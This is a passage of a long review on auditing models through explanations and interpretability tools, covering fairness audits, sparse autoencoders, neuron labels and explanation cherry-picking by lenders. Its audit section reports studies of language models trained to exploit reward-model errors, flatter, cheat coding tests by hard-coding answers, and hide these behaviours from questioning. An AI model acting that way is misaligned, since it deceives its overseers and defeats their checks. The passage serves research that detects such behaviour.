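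The evidence from the human audit is more tentative. Ratings based on occlusion and attention correlated moderately with measured unfairness, but ratings based on the explanations people found easiest to interpret had a correlation of only 0.12. Four of the six auditors said that explanations without positive or negative signs helped them more. No one in the study rated bias without an explanation, so it cannot show how much of the auditors' success came from reading the comments.

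Explanations were also a poor guide to which of several models was fairest. The researchers ranked models by the average explanation score of the group words and by unfairness measured directly on a separate sample. No explanation method consistently ranked them as well as the direct measurement, which ranked the Qwen3-4B variants perfectly. Many of the explanations also took more computing time than the swaps. An auditor who can list the group words and run the model therefore has little reason to compare models by their explanations.

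### Estimating how biased a model is

An auditor usually needs to know both whether a bias exists and how large it is. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five models to tell doctors from nurses. In the first model's training data, all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women. The proportions changed in steps from model to model until, in the last model's data, all the doctors were women and all the nurses were men.

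The researchers measured the bias directly by labelling test images by gender and comparing accuracy. They then tried to estimate it from explanations. They examined 200 Grad-CAM heat maps per model and counted those that highlighted a face, hair or other gendered feature. For TCAV, they compared each class's scores for the concepts "man" and "woman".

| Men among doctors, women among nurses | Accuracy gap | Heat maps on gendered features | Difference in TCAV scores |
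|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 points | 19% | 44.0 points |
| 75% | 3.7 points | 20% | 37.5 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points | 16% | 6.5 points |
| 25% | 9.2 points | 18% | 32.5 points |
| 0% | 25.9 points | 19% | 34.5 points |

The paper gives the accuracy gap for the balanced model as 2.0 points, but its own figures for the four groups imply 4.0.

The share of heat maps that highlighted gendered features hardly changed between models, even though the accuracy gap ranged from about 4 to 26 points. An auditor who saw that 16% of a model's maps highlighted faces could not tell, without comparing it to other models, that it was the balanced one. TCAV separated the balanced model from the others, but gave nearly the same result for models with gaps of 3.7 and 25.9 points. A third measure, based on how often the model was wrong when its heat map highlighted a gendered feature, followed the gap more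 closely but still overestimated it.

Tong and Kagal conclude that manual auditing estimates the degree of bias better than explanations do. The comparison somewhat favours manual auditing, because the accuracy gap it measures is also the standard for judging the other methods. A model could rely on gender in ways that do not affect its accuracy, and the explanations might have detected this.

Regardless of the standard chosen, examining heat maps took about as much work as labelling the images by gender. Heat maps could save work if they revealed several biases at once, so the researchers tested this with a model that identified basketball players partly by gender and partly by jersey colour. Most of the maps highlighted the clothing, which made it hard to estimate the effect of gender.

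### How a counterfactual can save queries

The theoretical argument for using explanations is stronger when an auditor can query a model but not inspect it. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an audit in which the auditor submits a case and the model's owner returns the output and an explanation. The auditor repeats this until they can say whether a chosen feature, such as a postcode, can ever change the output.

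Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If a fraction ε of all pairs would get two different outputs, the number of pairs needed to find one with probability 1 − δ is about

(1/ε) × log(1/δ)

For example, if the feature matters for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual can replace all these pairs. The classifier adds up the features x with weights w and a constant b, and its output depends on whether the total w·x + b is above or below zero. The points where the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary. The shortest way to a flat boundary is to move at right angles to it, since any sideways movement adds distance without bringing the case closer. For this boundary, the direction at right angles is w. If x″ is the nearest point on the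 boundary, then

x − x″ = λw, where λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖²

The counterfactual lies just beyond x″ in the same direction, so it changes each feature in proportion to that feature's weight. A feature it leaves unchanged has zero weight and never affects the output.

In the earlier loan model, w = (2, 1) and b = −9. The refused applicant's total is −2, so λ = −2/5. The counterfactual is therefore 0.8 more income and 0.4 more savings, the same one found earlier with squared changes. The two changes are in a ratio of 2 to 1, as are the weights. If the model also had an input for gender with a weight of zero, this counterfactual would leave gender unchanged.

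The proof requires straight-line distance and features that can take any value. As shown earlier, a tool that measures distance by adding up the changes would raise only income. An auditor who applied the rule to that answer would wrongly conclude that savings never matter. Many tools used in practice also limit the number of changed features or treat gender as a category, so their counterfactuals do not give the same guarantee. The proof also does not cover neural networks, whose boundaries can curve.

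Other explanations save fewer queries. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues assume that the owner returns the chain of rules behind each output, and the auditor searches for a chain that contains the chosen feature. On a credit-default dataset, this search took an average of 54 queries for the deepest tree they tried, compared with 905 for random testing. The comparison somewhat favors explanations, because the auditor can stop as soon as the feature appears in a rule, while random testing has to find a case where the feature changes the output.

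All these savings depend on the owner answering honestly. If the owner answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. If the owner can falsify only the explanations, the auditor can check them, but the extra queries can cancel the savings. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that even checking explanations for basic consistency can take an impractically large number of queries when there are many features.

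### Testing without a ranking

An auditor who can run the model can test a suspicion without a tool's ranking by changing one input, leaving the rest as they are, and comparing the outputs. This shows directly whether the model responds to that input, which a tool's highlighting of a watermark does not. It is best to compare probabilities where the owner provides them, because a change that affects every applicant's score may reverse the decision only in borderline cases.

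This test covers only the inputs that the auditor thinks of changing, and it misses proxies. In the loan experiment with women's colleges, changing an applicant's gender would have had no effect, because the model was given only the university. A model can also pass the test while its errors become more unequal. Wang and colleagues added copies of comments with the racial groups swapped to BERT's training data and retrained it. The average effect of a swap fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between Black and white groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in comments wrongly flagged as toxic grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

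Comparing error rates across groups would reveal those gaps. It can also detect the effects of a proxy that nobody has identified, because the auditor need not know which input causes the errors. But the auditor needs the correct answer for each case and a record of each person's group. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate all of its errors.

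Equal error rates do not prove equal treatment either. Another way of retraining BERT removed the racial gap in overall accuracy, yet the average effect of swapping groups rose from 3.17 to 3.83 points. Measured accuracy also depends on the test data. Tong and Kagal's last model, trained only on images of female doctors and male nurses, was 86% accurate on test images with the same pattern but 73% accurate when all four groups counted equally.

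Rare faults are also easy to miss, because they barely change an average. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarised heat maps by the objects they highlight across many images, and found shortcuts that affected only a small fraction of cases and had little effect on accuracy. An auditor could use such a summary to choose which objects to remove or alter in a direct test.

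## Tools that look inside language models

Tools that read a language model's internal activity could help an auditor choose which inputs to change, because they examine the steps between the prompt and the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so a tool has to turn them into a few reasons in words.

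### From activations to a displayed reason

A tool's designer first chooses a unit to explain. A neuron is a number that the network computes at one layer, and it sets how much of one fixed pattern the network adds to the activations. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, such as the average difference in activations between honest and dishonest answers. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions and uses only a few at a time.

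For activations h, a standard sparse autoencoder computes a strength f(i) ≥ 0 for each of its units and rebuilds the activations from them:

ĥ = b + Σ f(i) × d(i)

Here d(i) is the direction of unit i, with length 1, and b is a constant. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the units, which pushes most of them to zero. The developer sets the balance between the two terms with λ. Some versions drop the second term and limit how many units can be active at once.

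This objective can affect which reasons an auditor sees, even though it doesn't refer to human concepts or to the model's answer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the activations for a biography are 3 times a direction for "woman" plus 4 times a direction for "professor", and that the two directions are at right angles. Two separate units can rebuild these activations exactly with a total strength of 7, but one unit that points along the sum needs a strength of only 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. If biographies of women professors are common in the training text, the objective may favour a single unit for them. An auditor would then see "women professors" as one reason, with no separate entry for gender. The auditor also doesn't see anything the units fail to rebuild, because it has no label.

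Each unit then needs a label. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 units. For each unit, they collected texts in which it was highly active and asked the language model Qwen3-14B to describe the common pattern in a sentence or two. They gave the model no texts in which the unit was inactive, so it could easily write a label that was too broad.

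Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron for the Titanic that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool had used only the words before each activation.

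A label can describe what activates a unit but omit what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

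Finally, the tool ranks the units for a particular output and discards most of them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) took the 50 most active units at each position in the text. A language model then scored each position on whether its units shared a theme, and the researchers dropped low-scoring positions as probable noise. This makes the display easier to read, but it could also remove a position where a hidden behaviour appears beside an unrelated topic. Ranking by activity can also give a high place to a unit that has little effect on the answer. To check a unit's effect, someone has to change the unit and see whether the answer changes.

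### How many units to show

Guo and colleagues measured how much the number of displayed units matters. They trained one language model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on only non-toxic comments. A judge saw a piece of text, one model's continuation of it, and the labels of up to five important units, and had to say whether that model's training data had included toxic comments.

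The researchers first calculated how well an ideal judge could do:

value of the display = accuracy of an ideal judge who sees it − accuracy of an ideal judge who sees nothing

The ideal judge knows how often each display goes with each model. The value rose until the display had three units, then levelled off. With three units, it fell short of the best achievable result by about 4% of the total value available.

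Actual judges may need more units than an ideal judge. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-14B as the judge and did not test people. One or two units did not improve its accuracy, three improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. A designer who relied on the ideal judge and stopped at three units would have missed half of the improvement that five units gave.

Even these figures may not carry over to people. Qwen3-14B also wrote the labels, and it may interpret its own wording better than a person would. Like Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, the ideal judge has an unrealistic advantage because it has learned from labelled examples of both models.

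### Neurons or learned units

Researchers turned to learned units, such as those of sparse autoencoders, because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, including one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, pointing to a single neuron is a poor way to state a model's reason.

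Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks this view is mostly wrong. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

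Part of the disagreement is about whether the inputs a neuron responds to are related. Cammarata followed a neuron during training and found that it first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knew this history could see one idea that had spread, even though the final list of inputs could seem unrelated on its own.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each word to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. A language model given a neuron's description could predict with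 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is probably easy to rule out. Some neurons did have separate roles, such as one for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes. Labelling that neuron only "Colorado" would hide its second role.

Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron, for example, responds to both password software and the Gospels, but adds the name "John" in both cases. That output could be counted as one concept, the name, or as two, the things the name refers to.

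An explanation built from readable neurons can still be long. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description in neurons can be as sparse as one in autoencoder units, but "sparse" is relative. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons must stay active on each word or part of a word, in 23 open models of different sizes, to keep the rise in prediction error within Tigges and colleagues' 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving predictions in general, but a list of the top five could still leave out a great deal.

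The choice of unit changes both the wording and the source of the reasons an auditor sees. Neurons are parts of the model, so they do not depend on λ or on the text used to train an autoencoder. In the biography example, the auditor would see whatever combination of gender and profession the model's neurons use. Labels based on what neurons add would also show "John" as a reason where the automatic description does not. But a fact may be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts.

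Researchers also need a tool to read the effects of neurons. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these concepts from a much larger volume of automatic processing, so a factor that works only through that processing might not appear in the list.

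The J-lens averages measurements from many positions in text, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe a revised version that mostly ignores groups of positions that give poor readouts and filters out words it treats as spurious. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The filter also gives its designers another way to influence which concepts an auditor can see.

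### Several explanations for the same activity

In the biography example, "woman" at strength 3 with "professor" at strength 4 rebuilds the activations exactly, and so does "women professors" at strength 5. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a perfect reconstruction which description is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many common questions about a model's internals may not meet this condition, and that this helps explain why findings about them are often false or fail to generalise.

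Experiments on the model can rule out some descriptions. For example, an auditor could remove only the "woman" direction and check whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, a display that shows only "women professors" has hidden a useful distinction. If it doesn't, either description may still fit, and the auditor needs further tests to choose between them.

Méloux and colleagues also warn that a tool can produce plausible reasons where there are none. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance matches. Sparse autoencoders and other internal tools can also produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. An auditor who searches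 thousands of labels for a suspected bias runs the same risk, and can guard against it by repeating the search on a random network or on a model known not to have the bias.

### Descriptions in free text

A tool can also describe activations in sentences instead of picking from a fixed set of units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives the activations h for a single position and writes a text z. The other tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training reduces

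‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. After training, the texts preserved enough information to account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The method helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the texts the method produced repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". The texts led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Because the training data independently confirmed the explanation, this case is better evidence than a plausible text alone.

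The texts also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the passage, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown.

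The starting point of training may also influence the reasons. Before the main training, both copies learned from summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The style of these summaries persisted, and the researchers accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

Which positions in a response a tool examines can matter as much as which method it uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test, even if its written response never said so. They examined 50 random positions in each response. On 10 of 16 sets of test tasks, the tool's texts mentioned a test in more than 5% of the responses, and on seven of those 10 the model's writing never did. But on one task about blackmail, the model's writing mentioned a test more often than the tool did. The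 responses were thousands of words or word parts long, and the 50 positions usually missed the relevant passage.

### Audits with and without internal tools

Auditors need to know whether these tools help them find anything that questioning the model could not. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of people to discover it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded.

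Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly showed that all reward models share 52 preferences, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

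Three of the four teams succeeded, but this does not show which tools were responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work in which Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have.

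Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained both a sparse autoencoder and their text-writing tool on general data. Agents with the text-writing tool could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without that access. Their units revealed individual preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

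This success depended on choices that an auditor might not get right in advance:

- The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found signs of the objective. When they trained the tool on a later layer, the texts mentioned individual preferences but never reward models.
- The text-writing tool started as a copy of the audited model, so it could draw on what that model had learned from the invented documents. An auditor without the model's weights could not build such a tool.
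- Some agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They often found the documents almost immediately, and the tool brought no benefit. It also did not significantly increase the number of preferences that agents found in the other conditions.

AuditBench tests more kinds of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave language models 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained some models on documents that describe the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted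 as a success if any guess was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how five internal tools changed this rate on average: sparse autoencoders, two ways of pushing activations in a chosen direction, a method that reads activations as words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average effect of internal tools |
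|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The averages combine very different tools. Pushing activations towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. For models in the first row, success averaged 46.9% across all five tools, but the published figures imply about 51% without this one. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

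The most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. One has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may output information that does not appear in its replies as an assistant. When the agent had to operate this tool itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool. When another language model generated varied prompts and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Both versions had the same access to the audited model, so the gain came from how the tool selected and presented evidence.

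Sparse autoencoders also gave the agent useful evidence that it could not interpret. In one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, units about governance and regulation led the agent to the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But for models that cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the units related to the format of competitive programming tasks. These labels gave the agent a relevant topic, but it still had to guess what was wrong, so it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

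A more capable investigator may be able to do more with internal tools than these results suggest. But the planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop during ordinary training, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow training of this kind tends to change a small and readable part of a model.

Neurons may do better than autoencoder units in some audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This method requires both versions of the model. Neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

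### A model built around listed concepts

Another approach is to choose the concepts first and build the model around them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The researchers extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a model to label text with these concepts and used the labels to train Steerling-8B.

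The concepts sit just before the model's final calculation, where it scores each possible next word. In simplified form, the score for a word y is

score(y) = Σ c(k) × w(k, y) + unlisted(y)

Here c(k) is the strength of concept k, w(k, y) is its effect on the word, and the last term covers everything outside the list. Because this sum produces the score, the contributions are exact, and nobody has to estimate them or label the units afterwards. A user can also weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

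The exactness applies to this last step, but most of the network's computation comes earlier, when it calculates how strongly each concept applies. A display could correctly show that "financial risk" lowered the score of a word without explaining why the model detected financial risk in an applicant's letter. Steerling-8B also links outputs to words in the prompt and to training data, but it calculates those links separately.

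The list limits which reasons the tool can name. If no concept covers a particular proxy for gender, the proxy cannot appear under its own name, even if it decides the answer. Merging tags has a similar effect, because the display cannot distinguish ideas that share a tag. Madsen and colleagues accept that a fixed list cannot capture everything in a text, so they include an "unknown" channel for the rest. When this channel makes a large contribution, an auditor can at least see that something unnamed mattered, which a list of the top autoencoder units does not show.

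Removing the unknown channel would force every answer through the listed concepts, but would probably make the model less capable. The model might also learn to encode unlisted information in a listed concept, so that "financial risk" might come to include signs of an applicant's gender. The label would then be incomplete, like a neuron's label, and an auditor would have to test it by changing the input.

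The concepts seem to reduce capability only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training, so the researchers also trained smaller models with and without the concepts. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold.

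## Explanations supplied by the party under review, and what the law requires

In most of the work described so far, the person who chose the explanation wanted to find out how the model behaved. But when a lender explains why it refused a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal or argue that it was discriminatory. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first setting cooperative and the second adversarial. In an adversarial setting, the provider gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest, and it can usually choose from many explanations. Bordt and colleagues report more than 100 different counterfactual explanations per applicant for a single model on the German Credit data.

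*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that providers can also engineer explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. A provider can mislead just by choosing among true explanations, as in the earlier example of the bank that left out gender.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender called Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and is accepted. Bob does not tell her that the model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man.

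Bob had said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. The explanation he withheld changes one feature and the one he gave changes two, so he broke his own rule. Hinns and colleagues build their definition on this kind of breach. The provider first specifies a set of models F, a set of explanation methods M, and a utility function u that scores how good each explanation is. For an applicant x, the available explanations are

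E(x) = { the explanation that method m gives for model f at x, for every f in F and m in M }

The provider ranks the explanations by u and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Any explanation that does not rank first is cherry-picked. If a method makes random choices, each seed counts as a separate method.

Under this definition, whether an explanation is cherry-picked depends on the stated rule. If Bob had announced from the start that he never mentions features an applicant cannot change, giving Alice the same explanation would not have been cherry-picking, but she would have learned just as little about the role of gender. Hinns and colleagues leave open whether a given rule is fair.

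A provider can also choose the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five changes would each bring approval:

| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
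| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Option A changes the fewest features, so a lender that ranks by this count but returns C is cherry-picking. But the lender could look at all five options and then announce that it ranks by distance, which puts C first by 0.019. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance". It is hard to challenge because distance is a standard criterion that an honest lender might also use.

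The distances also depend on how income and age are scaled. The researchers scaled each by its range among the applicant and the five options. If they had used ranges of €500,000 for income and 60 years for age, A would again be the nearest option.

### How much an outsider can detect

An auditor has the best chance of detecting manipulated explanations with full access to the stated procedure, including the code, model, random seeds and ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, using a model that combines many decision trees and running the counterfactual tool DiCE ten times for each person. Their simulated provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

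When the provider claimed to rank by distance, an auditor who reran the procedure on ten people could see that some reported explanations were not the nearest available. The auditor could not detect a problem from the same ten people if the provider instead claimed to rank by the number of changed features, because many explanations tied on that measure. Among the first 100 people, the provider had withheld a better explanation from eight.

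Sample size therefore matters. If 8% of cases expose the selection, ten randomly chosen cases will all miss it about 43% of the time. An auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who finds a single better explanation has proved that the provider broke its stated rule. If the sample is clean, the provider may still have broken the rule in other cases, or tried other rules first without disclosing them.

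An auditor with partial access may know the method but not the random seeds, or may be unable to see the model. The researchers varied the seeds of both the model and DiCE, and compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. Each run covered the same 500 people. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, even though it had fewer options. This version of DiCE stops at the first change that works, and a smaller search space sometimes led it to a simpler one.

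The restriction tended to have a detectable effect, since most pairs differed in the expected direction. But an auditor who sees only one set of explanations cannot tell whether its quality is due to selection or an unlucky random seed. Switching to another version of DiCE made an even larger difference than changing the seed.

These tests used three standard quality measures: the number of changes, the distance between the original and changed person, and how realistic the changed person is. An auditor could instead count how often sex appears among the changed features. If it never appears in hundreds of explanations, while unrestricted runs often include it, the provider has probably excluded it. But many honest providers exclude features that applicants cannot change, so the auditor could not infer the provider's motive from the count.

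People who have only the explanations, such as refused applicants who pool their letters or a journalist who collects them, are in the weakest position. If the model and the explanation method could be anything, some combination of the two could have produced any explanation, and nobody can show that a better one existed.

Some knowledge of the model can help an auditor check a lender's explanations. Suppose a lender claims to use a weighted sum, but in its letters it tells women to earn more and men to earn less. In a weighted sum of income and gender, extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction, so no such formula could produce both pieces of advice. The lender's description must then be false or incomplete. This check works only for simple models, since a flexible one could produce almost any pattern.

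### The argument for testing the model instead

Bordt and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that after-the-fact explanations cannot meet the law's requirements when interests conflict. People are supposed to use explanations to decide whether to trust a system, to contest its decisions or to get a better result next time. All of these uses require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model has many defensible explanations, and there is no agreed standard for choosing the correct one, so an examiner has no firm basis for objecting to the one the provider prefers.

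Besides the method, its settings and the comparison data, the provider can choose the model. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations of one model for a typical applicant and tried them on a second model that had made the same decision. Fewer than half also worked for the second model. A provider with several accurate models could therefore choose one whose explanations suit it.

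Human experts can also choose which explanations to give, but a doctor who repeatedly gives bad ones will lose patients' trust. A lender may deal with a refused applicant only once, so it has less reason to be candid.

The last step of the argument is that an examiner who can check the provider's explanations does not need them. Checking whether an explanation has anything to do with the model requires submitting cases and seeing the outputs. An examiner with that access can test the model for discrimination directly, on data they choose. The experiments on toxic-comment classifiers described earlier support this step, since direct tests ranked models by fairness more reliably than explanation scores did.

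The argument is weaker for applicants, who cannot run the model. By giving a counterfactual explanation, the lender at least commits to a claim that applicants can check. Alice followed the advice in Bob's letter and was accepted. If the advice had been false, her second application could have exposed it, provided Bob had not changed the model in the meantime. But the letter did not help her contest the role of gender. An explanation chosen by the lender can therefore be useful advice but poor evidence that the decision was fair.

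Bordt and colleagues suggest that a legislator who wants to give providers no discretion should require simple, interpretable models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but say they know of no research that tests this in adversarial settings. The Lending Club case gives some reason to doubt their expectation, because even that logistic regression allowed several accurate explanations of the same refusal.

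### Limiting the provider's choice

One response is to settle the method before anyone sees the results. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose every setting and random seed, and that regulators or industries decide in advance which seeds to use or how to combine several runs. Providers should state any search limit as a number of steps, because a time limit gives different results on different computers. In banking, a shared standard could also set the ranking rule and specify which features explanations may change.

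Requiring a standard explanation method would stop a lender from trying several methods and keeping the most convenient result, but the lender could still choose a model that looks good under the standard. Someone would also have to set the standard, and a rule that suits most applicants may give others advice they cannot follow.

Auditors with direct access to a model don't have to rely on an explanation chosen by the lender. Even an auditor who can only submit cases can compare approval rates between groups, and one who also has the code and training data can retrain the model and test alternatives. Bordt and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how many of the law's requirements an auditor could check by submitting cases. Auditors also have limited time, and lenders may want to keep their models secret. A lender could also pass the audit with a substitute model unless the auditor can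 confirm that the model being tested makes the real decisions.

Cryptography can help with both secrecy and substitution. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that ties the bank to the model's internal numbers without revealing them. The bank then sends each applicant the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. With the proof, the applicant's computer can confirm that the bank ran the stated method on the committed model, without having access to the model itself.

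LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the case, so a bank could normally rerun LIME until it got a result it liked. ExpProof prevents this by generating the copies from two random numbers, one that the bank commits to in advance and one that the customer supplies with the application, so neither side can steer the outcome alone.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 features. With standard LIME and 300 random copies, producing a proof for a small neural network took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times are weak evidence about large models. Converting the networks to a form the proof software could handle lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

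LIME gives an empty explanation when every altered copy of the input gets the same decision. To avoid this, the researchers also tried a version that first finds a nearby point where the decision changes and then explains that point. Its explanations matched the model's decisions at least as well as the standard version's, but producing a proof took 4.85 minutes on average, compared with 1.17.

A valid proof shows that the bank followed the stated method, but not that the method was a good choice, and the bank may have picked the method's settings before committing to them. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof cannot prevent manipulation of the model itself, which would require a separate proof of how the bank trained it. ExpProof can therefore complement, but not replace, a standard method set by someone other than the bank.

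### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

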